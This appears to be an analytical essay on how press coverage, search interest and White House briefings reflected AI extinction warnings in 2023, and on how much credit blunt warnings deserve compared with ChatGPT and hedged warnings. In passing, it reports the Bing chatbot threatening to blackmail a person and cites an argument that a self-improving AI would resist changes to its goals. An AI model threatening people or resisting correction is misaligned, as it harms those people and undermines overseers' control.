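Ryazanov and his colleagues used a method from linguistics called frame semantics to find out what the articles were about. A frame is a type of situation with a set of roles. The verb "warn" evokes a frame called Warning, in which a speaker warns somebody about a topic. The researchers ran software that labelled about 420,000 frames in the 49,120 sentences that mention AI. They then picked out 19 fairly common frames related to danger, such as Warning, Weapon, Theft and Catastrophe, and compared how often each occurred before and after the release.

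The share of AI articles containing at least one danger frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, but most of the increase in the number of such articles came from the growth in AI news overall. Before the release, the 18 sites published about 132 AI articles a month, of which about 50 contained a danger frame. Afterwards they published about 842 a month, and the number with a danger frame rose 7.6-fold to about 377. If the share had stayed at 37.7 percent, that number would still have reached about 317. The growth in AI news therefore added about 270 articles a month with danger frames, and journalists' greater emphasis on danger added about 60.

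Even the 1.2 may be slightly too high, because an article that mentions AI twelve times has more chances to include a word like "risk" than one that mentions it nine times, though the journalist may be no more worried. But the shift toward danger was real, if modest, since danger frames also rose as a share of all frames, from 1.76 to 2.19 percent, and longer discussions of AI would not by themselves produce that increase.

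The vaguer frames grew most. Warning occurred 37 times before the release and 845 times after it, and its share of all frames tripled. The share of a frame for risky situations, which does not require the writer to name a victim, nearly doubled, while a similar frame that does require one grew by only about 40 percent. The frames for killing, destroying and catastrophe showed no statistically significant change in their shares. The software recorded only that somebody was warning about something, so the tripling of Warning does not show that the press was covering Yudkowsky and Hinton heavily. One of the researchers' examples of the frame is a sentence about artists who warn people against using AI-generated images.

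Roe and Perkins sorted their 671 headlines by hand and put 248 of them, or 37 percent, under "Impending Danger", the largest of their six themes. Another 26 percent explained what AI is or described a new product, and about 13 percent described something useful that AI could do. The headlines, at least, fit the complaint in Techdirt that the coverage of 2023 was a panic. But the theme combines extinction with ordinary economic worries, so it includes both an Independent headline about Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation" and the Daily Mail's "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk". Roe and Perkins did not count the extinction headlines separately or break down their themes by month, so 37 percent is only an upper limit on the share of headlines about extinction.

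### How much of it concerned extinction

Ryazanov and his colleagues counted existential risk separately, but only in a small sample. Two of them, a computer scientist and a social scientist, each read 200 sentences with danger frames from before the release and 200 from after it. They decided whether AI was the source of the danger and, if so, what kind of danger it was. In the table, the computer scientist's count is before the slash and the social scientist's is after it.

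| What the sentence presents as the danger | Before, of 200 | After, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, including extinction | 23 / 21 | 33 / 35 |
| Broad or unspecified risks from AI | 26 / 32 | 56 / 61 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 / 4 | 17 / 16 |
| Loss of jobs | 6 / 5 | 11 / 16 |
| Particular reported cases | 6 / 0 | 11 / 7 |
| All sentences with AI as the source of danger | 70 / 62 | 128 / 135 |

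In the remaining sentences AI was harmless, helpful or hard to classify. Before the release, many sentences about danger presented AI as a remedy for some other danger. After it, such sentences were much rarer, and AI itself was the threat in about two thirds of sentences about danger, up from one third.

The researchers attribute this mainly to specific misuses, such as fraud, and secondarily to unspecified threats. Chatbots had made it easier to write convincing scam emails and to cheat in exams, and the press reported this. But judging by the researchers' table, unspecified threats seem to have mattered at least as much. By the computer scientist's count, they added 30 sentences, while crime, jobs and reported cases together added 18. By the social scientist's count, unspecified threats added 29 and the other three together added 30. Existential risk added 10 sentences by one count and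 14 by the other, but its share of the sentences in which AI was the danger fell from about a third to about a quarter.

In the months when extinction from AI became a well-known concern, news coverage of AI's other dangers grew even faster than coverage of extinction. These figures therefore give little support to the complaint that talk of extinction crowds out AI's present harms.

We can also use the figures to estimate how much AI news concerned extinction. The danger frames total 861 before the release and 8,146 after it. If existential risk made up about 11 percent of the first group and 17 percent of the second, as in the hand-read samples, it appeared about 95 times before the release and nearly 1,400 times after it, an almost fifteenfold rise. Sentences mentioning AI grew only a little more than sevenfold, from about 5,900 to about 43,000, so the share of them that concerned existential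 risk roughly doubled, from about one in sixty to about one in thirty.

This estimate is rough because some sentences contain more than one danger frame and the hand-read samples are small. On a standard test, the computer scientist's rise from 23 to 33 could easily be chance, and the social scientist's rise from 21 to 35 is barely statistically significant. The true change in the share could be anything from almost nothing to a tripling. The estimate may also miss some talk of extinction. "Hinton warned about the dangers of AI" would count as unspecified even in an article about the end of humanity, and "It could kill us all" would not count at all because it does not name AI.

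The uncertainty matters less for the absolute number. Even if the share did not change, someone who read the news in general would have come across extinction about seven times as often after the release as before. Ryazanov and his colleagues likewise note that almost every AI topic took up more space in the news after November 2022. In agenda-setting theory, repeated coverage makes an issue seem important, so the increase is good evidence that the subject became more familiar, but poor evidence that blunt warnings were the reason. By the estimate above, about half of the increase would have happened if journalists had kept mentioning extinction in the same share of AI stories while AI news grew. The other half could be due to chance or to any of that spring's warnings, hedged or blunt.

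The share of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence did not grow. The term appeared in 15 articles before the release and 100 after, about 1.9 percent both times. This is surprising if the arguments of people like Yudkowsky were spreading through the press, because those arguments are about AI that does not exist yet and would be far more capable than a chatbot. Journalists may have reported the conclusion that AI could kill everyone without the reasoning behind it, or may have written about "superintelligence" or simply "AI" instead.

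### A longer view from Britain and Sweden

Newspapers had been using the phrase "existential risk" for years. Brigitte Nerlich, who writes a blog at the University of Nottingham, searched the Nexis news database on June 8, 2023 for articles that mentioned it together with AI. She found more than 2,000 English-language items since 2005, with a clear increase from around 2017, and about 200 in British newspapers (Nerlich, 2023, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*). This is not many for 18 years, since the 18 websites that Ryazanov and his colleagues studied published as many articles about AI in less than three months of early 2023.

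Her British articles begin in 2007 and show who could raise the subject in a serious newspaper before 2023. In 2012 Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, helped to set up a centre at Cambridge for the study of existential risk, which some tabloids nicknamed the centre for Terminator studies. Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in the Independent in 2014 that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. Musk appeared more often from 2015, usually for an alarming comparison, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom appeared regularly throughout. So the taboo was never complete. The press would print a warning from someone eminent or rich, but it treated extinction as a distant prospect.

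Nerlich describes 2023 as the year the discussion exploded. She credits "insiders", and names Hinton, the pause letter, the extinction statement and Sam Altman, but does not mention Yudkowsky. This is weak evidence against the idea that he led the British debate, because she read only a couple of hundred articles and searched for "existential risk", a term used by academics and institutes. Her search may have missed articles that quoted people saying bluntly that everyone will die.

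In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied opinion pieces in the Swedish press from 2000 to October 2023. Yudkowsky's interviews could have had only an indirect effect in Sweden. Of the 74 pieces that were really about AI, 32 made no argument about risk, 31 were about short-term risks such as bias and lost jobs, and only 11 were about long-term risks, a category that covers hypothetical dangers as well as existential ones. After ChatGPT's release, coverage of short-term risks grew most, and coverage of long-term risks grew modestly. Bruinsma and colleagues write in their introduction that much media attention had turned to long-term risks and human extinction since the pause letter, and they call Yudkowsky one of the most influential voices, but their count does not show this shift in Sweden.

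A small number of people wrote the 11 pieces. Academics alone wrote eight, and people from industry wrote or helped to write the other three. A single mathematician was responsible for four. Politicians, non-profit organisations and academic computer scientists wrote none, though the computer scientists did write about AI, mostly about short-term risks. With so few pieces, one prolific author can make interest in the subject look more widespread in the country than it was.

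One of these pieces appeared in the Gothenburg daily Göteborgs-Posten on February 18, 2023, two days before the Bankless interview. It accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette, and argued that systems like ChatGPT were only a small step from AGI and that this was a major existential risk to humanity. On February 24 the same newspaper ran a piece by one of the paper's co-authors, whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". A regional Swedish newspaper had therefore published both a warning about extinction and the standard objection to it a month before the TIME article. One newspaper cannot show how common this was, but it does show that an editor could print such a warning before Yudkowsky's interview and article appeared.

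### Coverage after 2023

Later studies suggest that extinction became a regular topic in AI news but not a main one. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The study used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to summarise every harm that the articles attributed to AI, and arrived at six categories. Existential risks were the fifth most common, behind societal risks, legal and rights-related risks, unsafe content and cognitive risks, and ahead of only environmental risks.

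The same researchers looked more closely at six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). This time they used an existing list of seven kinds of risk, one of which covers AI systems' failures and limitations as well as their dangerous capabilities. In the United States, 20.0 percent of articles reported this kind of risk, compared with 37.3 percent for economic and environmental harm and 31.1 percent for malicious use. The 20.0 percent again covers far more than extinction, including stories about chatbots with weak safeguards.

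The researchers also found that when right-leaning American outlets wrote about this kind of risk, they concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control over civilization, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about systems that do not work properly. If Yudkowsky and the others had changed what the American press considered respectable, one might have expected that change to appear in the center first. But the researchers based this contrast on examples, not a separate count, and right-leaning outlets supplied only about 6 percent of the American articles.

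Studies from 2026 give two reasons for caution in reading any of this as a response to events. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compares AI news around the world and finds that North American outlets stress caution more than innovation or cooperation. This emphasis is closely associated with North American news being more negative in general than news from other regions, so some of the danger in American coverage of AI probably comes from how American journalists cover the news as a whole. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) reports that there is still relatively little large-scale research on AI discourse. It cites one analysis that sorted AI news into four storylines: existential risk, immediate social harms, a balanced view of risks, and effective accelerationism, the movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. By then existential risk was an established storyline in AI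 news, and it had organized opposition.

### How searches distort the counts

All these figures depend on the researchers' search terms. Bruinsma and colleagues searched Swedish opinion pages for AI and got 318 articles, but when they read them, only 74 were about AI. One of the rejected pieces was about military research and mentioned AI only as an example of a useful field. For a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horváthová (2025) studied British articles about existential risk from the six months after ChatGPT's release. In a pilot study, she found that articles with the right keywords often mentioned the theme only in passing. If the share of relevant articles in Nerlich's 2,000 results were no higher than in the Swedish sample, fewer than 500 would be about AI and existential risk. The share is probably higher, because her phrase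 is more specific, but it would still match a business column calling ChatGPT an existential risk to Google.

Searching for a narrow phrase also misses relevant articles. The extinction statement contains the words "risk of extinction", not "existential risk", so a short report that quoted only the statement would not have appeared in Nerlich's results. A broader list of terms finds more articles but changes what is being counted. Horváthová counted autonomous weapons as part of existential risk, though many people who warn about extinction would treat them as a separate problem. Allaham and colleagues drew nine of the 40 search terms for their six-country study from articles about AI incidents, which probably tilted their sample toward stories about things going wrong.

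Paywalls keep some of the most important articles out of these counts. Ryazanov and his colleagues had to leave out the New York Times and the Washington Post, and TIME is not among their 18 sites. Their data therefore include other journalists' responses to Yudkowsky's article and to the New York Times report on Hinton's departure, but not the two pieces themselves, unless one of the 18 sites reprinted them. Allaham and colleagues began their six-country study with 921,057 links. They had 178,172 after removing press releases and other unsuitable sites, and could read only 31,252 of those because of paywalls and dead links. None of these counts include the podcasts on which Yudkowsky reached much of his audience.

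Ryazanov and his colleagues found their articles through Google, which may favor recent pages. They collected their data in the middle of 2023, so their searches could have missed more of the older articles than the newer ones and exaggerated the rise. They thought the problem was not serious but could not measure it. It may partly explain the figure of 1 percent for Fox News before ChatGPT.

Duplicates are harder to deal with, because the right treatment depends on the question. Ryazanov and his colleagues retrieved 15,539 articles and deleted 4,827 of them as copies or near-copies, which makes sense for studying how journalists write. But if 50 newspapers print the same agency report about the extinction statement, it reaches 50 sets of readers, and the attention defense is about reaching readers. Deleting the copies probably understates the reach of the 2023 letter and statement more than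 that of ordinary stories about chatbots. Keeping them would overstate editors' interest, because one report would look like 50 separate decisions that extinction was worth writing about. Horváthová kept the later of two similar articles, which is harmless in a study of language but would make some dates too late in a study of who spoke first.

The most serious limitation of these studies, for judging the effect of the blunt warnings, is the dates they cover. Ryazanov and his colleagues divided their year of coverage at ChatGPT's release, so their second half combines April and May of 2023 with December 2022, when hardly anyone outside Yudkowsky's own circle had heard of him. Their data end on May 31, one day after the extinction statement, and Roe and Perkins's data end on the day of the statement. A weekly count of articles mentioning both AI and extinction, from late 2022 to the end of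 2023, would show whether coverage rose sharply in the week of the TIME article, in the week Hinton left Google, or only when the laboratory heads signed the extinction statement. Nerlich's timeline is the closest of these studies to such a count, but it covers 18 years, so the whole spring of 2023 appears as a single spike.

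## Separating the warnings from ChatGPT and from other messengers

Even a weekly count would show only when journalists began to write more about extinction, not why. Nobody can rerun 2023 with Yudkowsky saying less, so the nearest substitute is to look for times when the public had either a chatbot or a blunt warning, but not both.

### A chatbot, a blunt warning, or both

| | No blunt warning | Blunt warning |
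|---|---|---|
| No capable chatbot in public use | Before April 2022: specialists discuss extinction, and the press mentions it now and then | April 2022: Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post; long arguments on LessWrong, very little notice elsewhere |
| Capable chatbot in public use | December 2022 to mid-February 2023: a flood of AI news, mostly about schools, jobs and business | From February 20, 2023: Yudkowsky's podcasts and TIME article; extinction becomes a regular topic |

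Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity" on LessWrong on April 1, 2022. He wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, that its chance of survival was close to zero, and that people working on the problem should aim to help it "die with dignity", by which he meant slightly improving its odds of survival. The post was at least as bleak as what he told TIME's readers a year later. Regulars on the forum argued about it at length, and some wondered whether it was an April Fools' joke, but few people outside the forum noticed it.

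In the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, people talked about AI a great deal, but mostly about its more ordinary problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had been working since the summer of 2022 on ways to recognise machine-written text. He recalls in *Should GPT exist?* that the rest of the world suddenly noticed that problem in December. American television treated chatbots mainly as a business story. Extinction became a regular topic only in the spring, when the public had both the chatbot and the blunt warnings.

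Statisticians call this pattern an interaction. Let *A*(*c*, *b*) be the amount of public talk about extinction, where *c* is 1 if people have a capable chatbot and 0 if they don't, and *b* is 1 if someone prominent is warning bluntly and 0 if nobody is. If the two causes work independently, a blunt warning adds the same amount with or without a chatbot. The interaction is the difference between those two amounts:

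[*A*(1,1) − *A*(1,0)] − [*A*(0,1) − *A*(0,0)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the amount of talk about extinction is 1 with neither cause, 1 with only a blunt warning, 2 with only a chatbot, and 10 with both. The warning then adds nothing without the chatbot and 8 with it, so the interaction is 8. Each cause might plausibly need the other, because before ChatGPT a prediction that machines would kill everyone was unconnected to anything in most people's lives, and a chatbot that writes school essays does not by itself make people think about extinction.

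If ChatGPT and the blunt warnings each needed the other to make the subject discussable, it makes no sense to divide the credit between them into percentages. Such an interaction would strongly support defenders of the warnings, whose critics often credit ChatGPT as though that left nothing for Yudkowsky to have done. ChatGPT was coming whatever he did, so his contribution should be measured by how much he added to a world that already had it. On the invented numbers, he added most of the total.

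Those numbers measure Yudkowsky's effect only if ChatGPT had already had its full effect by mid-February. Perhaps ChatGPT alone would have raised talk of extinction to 2 after two months and to 9 after five, as more people used it and thought about where it was heading. Yudkowsky would then have added 1 point rather than 8, and the historical record would look the same. By April 2023 the public had also seen Bing threaten people and could use GPT-4, which was much more capable than the ChatGPT of December. The two periods with a chatbot therefore differ in much more than Yudkowsky's podcast appearance.

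The example from April 2022 has a different weakness. "Death with Dignity" appeared on a forum whose readers mostly knew the argument already, while the March 2023 article appeared in TIME, a mass-market magazine. ChatGPT may also explain why TIME published the article. I find it hard to dispute that ChatGPT was why the Bankless hosts wanted an episode on AI, but that leaves open whether the public in 2022 would have ignored a blunt warning in TIME or whether no editor would have published one.

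### Famous people without a chatbot

The warnings of 2014 and 2015 are a useful comparison because they reached a large audience before ChatGPT existed. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Stephen Hawking told the BBC in the same year that artificial intelligence could end mankind, and Elon Musk soon made similar remarks. In 2015, before he helped to found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman's warning was strong but not fully blunt, since he ranked the threat without saying that the worst would happen.

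Fame and a mass audience were not enough to make extinction an ordinary subject then. Musk and Hawking made headlines, but most of the people who built AI carried on as before. In an interview with Lovely, *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, Bengio guessed that about 0.1 percent of machine learning researchers used to pay attention to the question and that maybe 5 percent did by the autumn of 2023. He laughed as he said it, so the figures are loose guesses. In March 2023, someone who had co-written a recent article on the risk complained on LessWrong that Hawking, Bostrom and Musk had been speaking out for close to a decade without changing common understanding.

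The public was also already familiar with the idea. Geoffrey Miller, commenting on another forum that week, pointed out that for decades people had watched machines try to wipe out humanity in films such as *The Terminator*, and had treated it as science fiction. He suspected that journalists who look down on science fiction do listen to technology billionaires and top scientists. He may be right, but a technology billionaire and a top scientist had both given warnings in 2014.

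The comparison is still not a fair test of what happened in 2023. Hawking was a physicist and Musk ran car and rocket companies, while Hinton and Bengio had spent their careers building neural networks, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. To learn whether Hinton and Bengio's standing would have been enough without a chatbot, one would need to know how the press would have treated Hinton if he had issued his warning in 2015, but he did not yet believe it then.

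### What was in the news by March 23

The order of events shows fairly clearly that the TIME article did not start the change. On March 23, 2023, six days before the article appeared, Akash (2023) posted *The Overton Window widens*, a list of mainstream coverage of AI risk, on LessWrong. He had met people who worried they would look strange if they said that AI might overpower humanity. After searching for about an hour and asking some friends, he concluded that the Overton window was already wider than it might seem.

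*The Overton Window widens* gives his list in an appendix. It contains nothing by Yudkowsky. It includes a New York Times column by Ezra Klein, who cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave a 10 percent chance that humans would fail to control future AI, causing extinction or something about as bad. It also includes a Vox article on the case for slowing AI down and a TIME report that the Bing chatbot had threatened to blackmail Seth Lazar, who later criticized the extinction statement. Almost everything on the list was recent, and the one old item was Hawking's BBC interview.

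Others noticed the same thing. The day after Akash posted, a man writing a book on AI safety commented that he had hoped "to throw a brick through the overton window" but that things had already changed. In the LessWrong discussion of the TIME article, one reader said that what seemed possible to talk about had changed significantly over "the past few weeks". He can hardly have meant the effect of the article, which had just come out, or of the pause letter, which the press was only starting to cover.

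But a few weeks before the end of March would be late February or early March, just after the Bankless episode of February 20. So Yudkowsky's bluntness could have started the change even though his most famous piece of writing did not. The one piece of direct evidence comes from a reader of Akash's list. He reported that many entrepreneurs and investors he knew, with no connection to the AI safety community, were taking up the subject for the first time, and that "since Bankless" they had begun to refer to Yudkowsky by his first name alone. They were the sort of people who listen to a cryptocurrency podcast, so the episode plausibly reached them. It is less clear whether it reached Ezra Klein's editors.

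GPT-4's release and the aftermath of Bing's outbursts fell in the same few weeks, and some of the coverage came before the podcast. In mid-February, for example, Musk told a summit in Dubai that AI was one of the biggest risks to the future of civilization. A January poll, which Akash also cited, had found that 55 percent of Americans thought AI could one day threaten humanity's existence.

The list is useful for its date, but I would not put much weight on it as a measure of how much had changed. Akash compiled it to encourage people to speak up, and nobody made a similar list in March 2022 to compare it with. He also included a wide range of pieces, among them a CNN article about racist and sexist AI and an essay in which Bill Gates wrote that the danger of AI running out of control was no more urgent than it had been a few months earlier.

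### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

By May, journalists most wanted to hear from Hinton and Bengio. If Yudkowsky had persuaded them, or had made them feel free to speak, he would deserve indirect credit for much of the attention they drew. Both have explained several times what changed their minds, and neither mentions him in those explanations.

Hinton gave three reasons for his warning in a PBS interview, *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023). The first was that a year or two earlier he had tried PaLM, a large language model at Google, and found that it could explain why his jokes were funny, which he had long used as a test of whether a machine understood anything. The second was how much systems like ChatGPT knew. He estimated that they had about a trillion artificial connections, against some 100 trillion in a human brain, yet held thousands of times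 more common knowledge than any person. This suggested to him that they had a better way of getting information into the connections. He came to the third reason only a couple of months before the interview. Thousands of copies of one model can each learn from different data and then share what they learned by copying their connection strengths, at trillions of bits a second, while people share knowledge through sentences that carry a few hundred bits each.

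TIME (2023) dates Hinton's "slow eureka moment" to February, the month of Yudkowsky's Bankless interview. The timing is weak evidence that the interview influenced him, because his reasons are technical and the first of them is much older than the podcast. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had always "kind of ignored the existential threat" before, so he almost certainly already knew of it.

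Bengio's case is more instructive because he had already heard the arguments and understood them. One of his master's students had worried about extinction for a decade. In 2019 Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible*, computer scientist Stuart Russell's book on the danger of losing control of machines smarter than people. He followed its reasoning but continued his work because he thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away.

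Yoshua Bengio writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he looked for ChatGPT's failures when it came out and found some, but grew more and more impressed within a month or two. TIME's profile *Yoshua Bengio* describes his reaction as "visceral", but his own account is calmer. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had considered the main thing missing, and he had been working for two years on a method that might supply the rest. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He signed the pause letter, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody knew how to make such a system controllable. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, he said he probably would not have signed a year earlier.

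ChatGPT and the argument about AI risk again seem to have worked together, but this case doesn't give defenders of bluntness the support they need. Bengio had known the argument for at least three years, and it moved him only after ChatGPT appeared. The argument was Russell's, from a careful book by a well-known professor. ChatGPT gave Bengio a reason to think the problem was near, and a hedged version of the problem was then enough to move him.

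His account also shows that people could take months to react to ChatGPT. It came out at the end of November, and he was still working out what he thought in the spring. If many other scientists, editors and officials were as slow, a good deal of the talk in April and May was a delayed response to ChatGPT's release. That possibility makes the four-way comparison inconclusive.

People can misjudge what persuaded them, and a scientist would rather have been moved by evidence than by someone on a podcast. People may also believe something without being willing to say it. Hinton left Google partly because he knew he was censoring himself. Bengio told University Affairs, in *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’*, that many people had been worried about the risks but "didn't speak up for fear of being judged". A blunt speaker might have reduced that fear without changing what anybody believed.

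The TIME article came too late to have done this, at least for Hinton. A few days before it appeared, while he still worked for Google, an interviewer asked him about the chances of AI wiping out humanity, and he replied that it was "not inconceivable". Bengio may have owed something to people who had spoken up earlier, but he did not admire the blunt style. He wrote in August that "expressing certainty of upcoming doom" was incompatible with keeping an open mind, and he put it in the same sentence as ridiculing the danger as science fiction.

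### Blunt or hedged, not blunt or silent

The table at the start of this section compares a blunt warning with no blunt warning, and so it mixes up two things. Someone who goes on a podcast and says that everyone will die has done something by raising the subject at all, and something further by raising it in those words. The whole effect is the sum of two differences:

(blunt − silent) = (hedged − silent) + (blunt − hedged)

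Only the last difference is the effect of bluntness. If a hedged warning from the same person in the same week would have had nearly as much effect, bluntness added almost nothing, even if the blunt warnings had a large effect in 2023.

Many hedged warnings appeared that spring. In May, an Associated Press report published in The Christian Science Monitor as *Heed the warning signs?* (2023) said that sounding alarms about AI had become a popular pastime, and named Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger among those doing it. *The AI Dilemma’s Panic-as-a-Business* (Weiss-Blatt, 2023) listed the "AI Doomers" whom the mass media were promoting, starting with Altman and Tristan Harris, a campaigner against social media who had turned to AI.

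Some observers gave the hedged warnings the credit that others give to Yudkowsky. Six months after the pause letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the letter had failed to stop anything but had "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears". Bluntness is credited with the same effect, in nearly the same words, in the attention defense. Bengio dated a radical shift in opinion among the public and decision-makers to the letter, though as a signatory he is hardly neutral. Hinton thought the letter's demand was completely unrealistic and refused to sign, but conceded that it might have been a sensible way to get media attention.

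Ideally, we would compare a blunt and a hedged warning given in the same place at about the same time, and two cases come close. In one, Altman appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast a few days before Yudkowsky did. One listener to Altman's episode was astonished at how many of the talking points came from the community that worries about humanity's long-term survival. So even without Yudkowsky, Fridman's audience would have heard about the danger that month, in milder words and from someone who was building AI.

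The other case is an article that TIME itself published before Yudkowsky's, *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever*, which is on Akash's list. The passage Akash quotes explains that nobody knows how to adjust the goal of a self-improving AI, and that such a system should be expected to resist any attempt. The reasoning is much like Yudkowsky's, but the tone is far drier. Yet people remember his article, and MIRI says it was the most visited page on TIME's site for a week. This is perhaps the best evidence that blunt wording mattered. But his article also responded to the pause letter and appeared after GPT-4, either of which could have drawn readers to it. TIME's traffic figures for both articles would at least show how large the difference in readership was.

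The effects of tone and fame are also hard to separate, because the speakers who hedged were mostly eminent and Yudkowsky, who was blunt, was not. The Decoder (2023) reported that Hinton's warnings drew calls from Bernie Sanders, Musk and the White House, but he might have received the same calls if his warnings had been milder or stronger. He was also nearly blunt himself. When Lazarus pressed him for a number, he declined to give one and then said that someone with very little understanding of what is going on should say 50 percent. It would help to have the case of an eminent person who said flatly in April 2023 that everyone would die, or of an unknown person whose hedged warning reached a large audience, but I know of no good example of either.

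### What searches show

Google's figures on how often people search for a subject are available by the day or week, unlike most of the article counts. But Google sets the highest point on a graph at 100 and expresses everything else as a percentage of it, so a doubling could mean a hundred extra searches or a million.

Stewart (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, got around this by comparing searches for AI with searches for other subjects. He wrote on February 23, three days after the Bankless episode, so his graphs give a fair picture of interest after ChatGPT's release but before people had heard Yudkowsky. Since that release, Americans had searched for ChatGPT more than for Taylor Swift. Their searches for OpenAI had risen about fifteenfold, after years of usually trailing searches for Blockbuster, the defunct video-rental chain. Worldwide searches about AI in general had roughly tripled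 in less than a year, from about as many as for dinosaurs to about as many as for birds.

Searches about AI alignment had roughly quadrupled in two years, but only to about the level of searches about colonizing the moon. Stewart could not tell from the graph whether ChatGPT had affected them at all. If it had not, that would be the most direct evidence that a chatbot alone was not enough to make the subject discussable. But he judged by eye, and "alignment" is a specialist's word, so someone newly frightened of ChatGPT would be more likely to search for something else.

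Grunewald (2023) used Google search data from January 2022 onward in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*. Search interest in existential risk from AI rose rapidly in the spring of 2023, which he attributed largely to GPT-4 and four later events: the pause letter, the TIME article, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement. Interest then fell back toward its usual level. He measured searches for each subject in standard deviations from that subject's own average, so his results cannot show whether more people searched for one subject than for another.

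Grunewald studied whether talk of extinction drew attention away from AI's present harms. He did not try to separate the five events, but one of his checks is relevant. He estimated how searches for particular people moved with searches for existential risk, after allowing for interest in AI generally. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in Yudkowsky rose by 0.1, in Stuart Russell by 0.3, and in Emily Bender, who thinks the whole subject is a distraction, by 0.4. If Yudkowsky had been the main reason people became interested in the subject, searches for him would probably have followed searches for the risk more closely. But Grunewald says his model is not accurate, and he treated interest in the risk as the cause of interest in the person, which is the reverse of the attention defense.

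The drop in searches after the spring weakens the defense less than it may seem to. People search for a subject when it is new to them, and they can stop searching and still find it normal for a senator to bring it up.

### What daily figures could separate

The usual way to look for the effect of a dated event in such figures is an interrupted time series. One fits a trend to the days before the event and checks whether the line jumps afterwards. With several events the model is

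*y*ₜ = *a* + *bt* + *g*₁*S*₁(*t*) + *g*₂*S*₂(*t*) + … + *e*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the number of searches or articles on day *t*, *a* + *bt* is the trend, and *e*ₜ is the daily noise. Each *S* is 0 before its event and 1 from the day of the event onward, so each *g* is the size of the jump attributed to that event.

The method cannot separate the effect of the pause letter from that of Yudkowsky's TIME article, because the letter reached the press on March 29 and TIME published the article the same day. Their *S* terms are therefore identical, and the data can determine only the sum of the two jumps. A combined jump of 50 might be due entirely to the letter, entirely to the article, or to any mixture of the two. More data from other days would not help.

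Fridman released his interview with Yudkowsky on March 30. In principle one can separate its effect from that of the previous day's events, but the estimate rests on a single day. If the figures ordinarily vary by 20 percent from one day to the next, a single day could easily be off by 40 percent in either direction, which would hide all but an enormous effect. There may also have been no jump to find, because the interview is more than three hours long and people listened to it over weeks. Also on March 30, a reporter asked the White House about the TIME article. *Widening Overton Window*, a LessWrong thread from those days, treats the letter, the article, the interview and the reporter's question as one burst of "sudden attention", and daily data would separate them little better.

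Events further apart are easier to separate. GPT-4 came out 15 days before the TIME article, and Hinton's departure came a month after it, so daily figures could show whether interest in extinction jumped at GPT-4's release or only when the warnings reached the press. They could also show whether interest rose after the Bankless episode, but the New York Times had published its conversation with Bing only days earlier. Because each of Yudkowsky's big appearances came close to another event, while Hinton's departure and the extinction statement were more or less isolated, this method would work best for measuring the effect of the hedged warnings.

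Even a sharp jump in searches right after a warning may have another cause. Searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on June 5, 2025, stayed high until August 1, and dropped back the next day. The LessWrong discussion *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June* produced one possible explanation, a consultation with interested parties, but the consultation's dates didn't quite fit. Because the rise and fall were so abrupt, I suspect Google changed how it collected the data, though that is a guess. If a famous article had come out on June 4, its admirers would probably have credited it with the rise.

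Researchers could learn more by reading the articles. Some from that week must mention only the letter, some only Yudkowsky, and some both, and sorting them would show how much coverage he got apart from the letter. It would not show whether his article changed how seriously journalists took the letter, which would be a radical flank effect.

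## How politicians and officials responded

Transcripts often show which warning people had in mind, which search data cannot do. In the spring of 2023, reporters asked the White House about Yudkowsky's words and, two months later, about the extinction statement. British ministers answered or quoted some of the same warnings. These replies show whose words reached government, but it is harder to tell whether those words changed anything there.

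### The briefing of March 30

The day after the TIME article appeared, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about AI at the daily briefing of Karine Jean-Pierre, President Joe Biden's press secretary. The Independent's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means…* puts the exchange on a Friday. The White House transcript shows that this is a day too late. In it Jean-Pierre says that the Nashville school shooting, which happened on March 27, was three days ago, and that Transgender Day of Visibility, which falls on March 31, is tomorrow. The briefing therefore took place on Thursday, March 30. (She ended it by wishing everyone a great weekend, which may explain the mistake.)

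Doocy began with the pause letter, saying that a thousand of the world's smartest people saw profound risks to society and wanted regulation. He asked whether they would get it. Jean-Pierre answered seriously. She cited the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had published in October 2022, and said that a "comprehensive process" was under way to coordinate the federal approach.

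Doocy then cited Yudkowsky without naming him, saying that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was warning that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who remarked on his delivery. Doocy said that it sounded crazy and asked whether it was. She repeated that there was a comprehensive process. When he asked whether Biden worried that AI might become self-aware, she said that the administration was taking the matter very seriously, and a moment later thanked him for the drama. The next reporter introduced a question about an American journalist in a Russian jail as "a little more serious topic".

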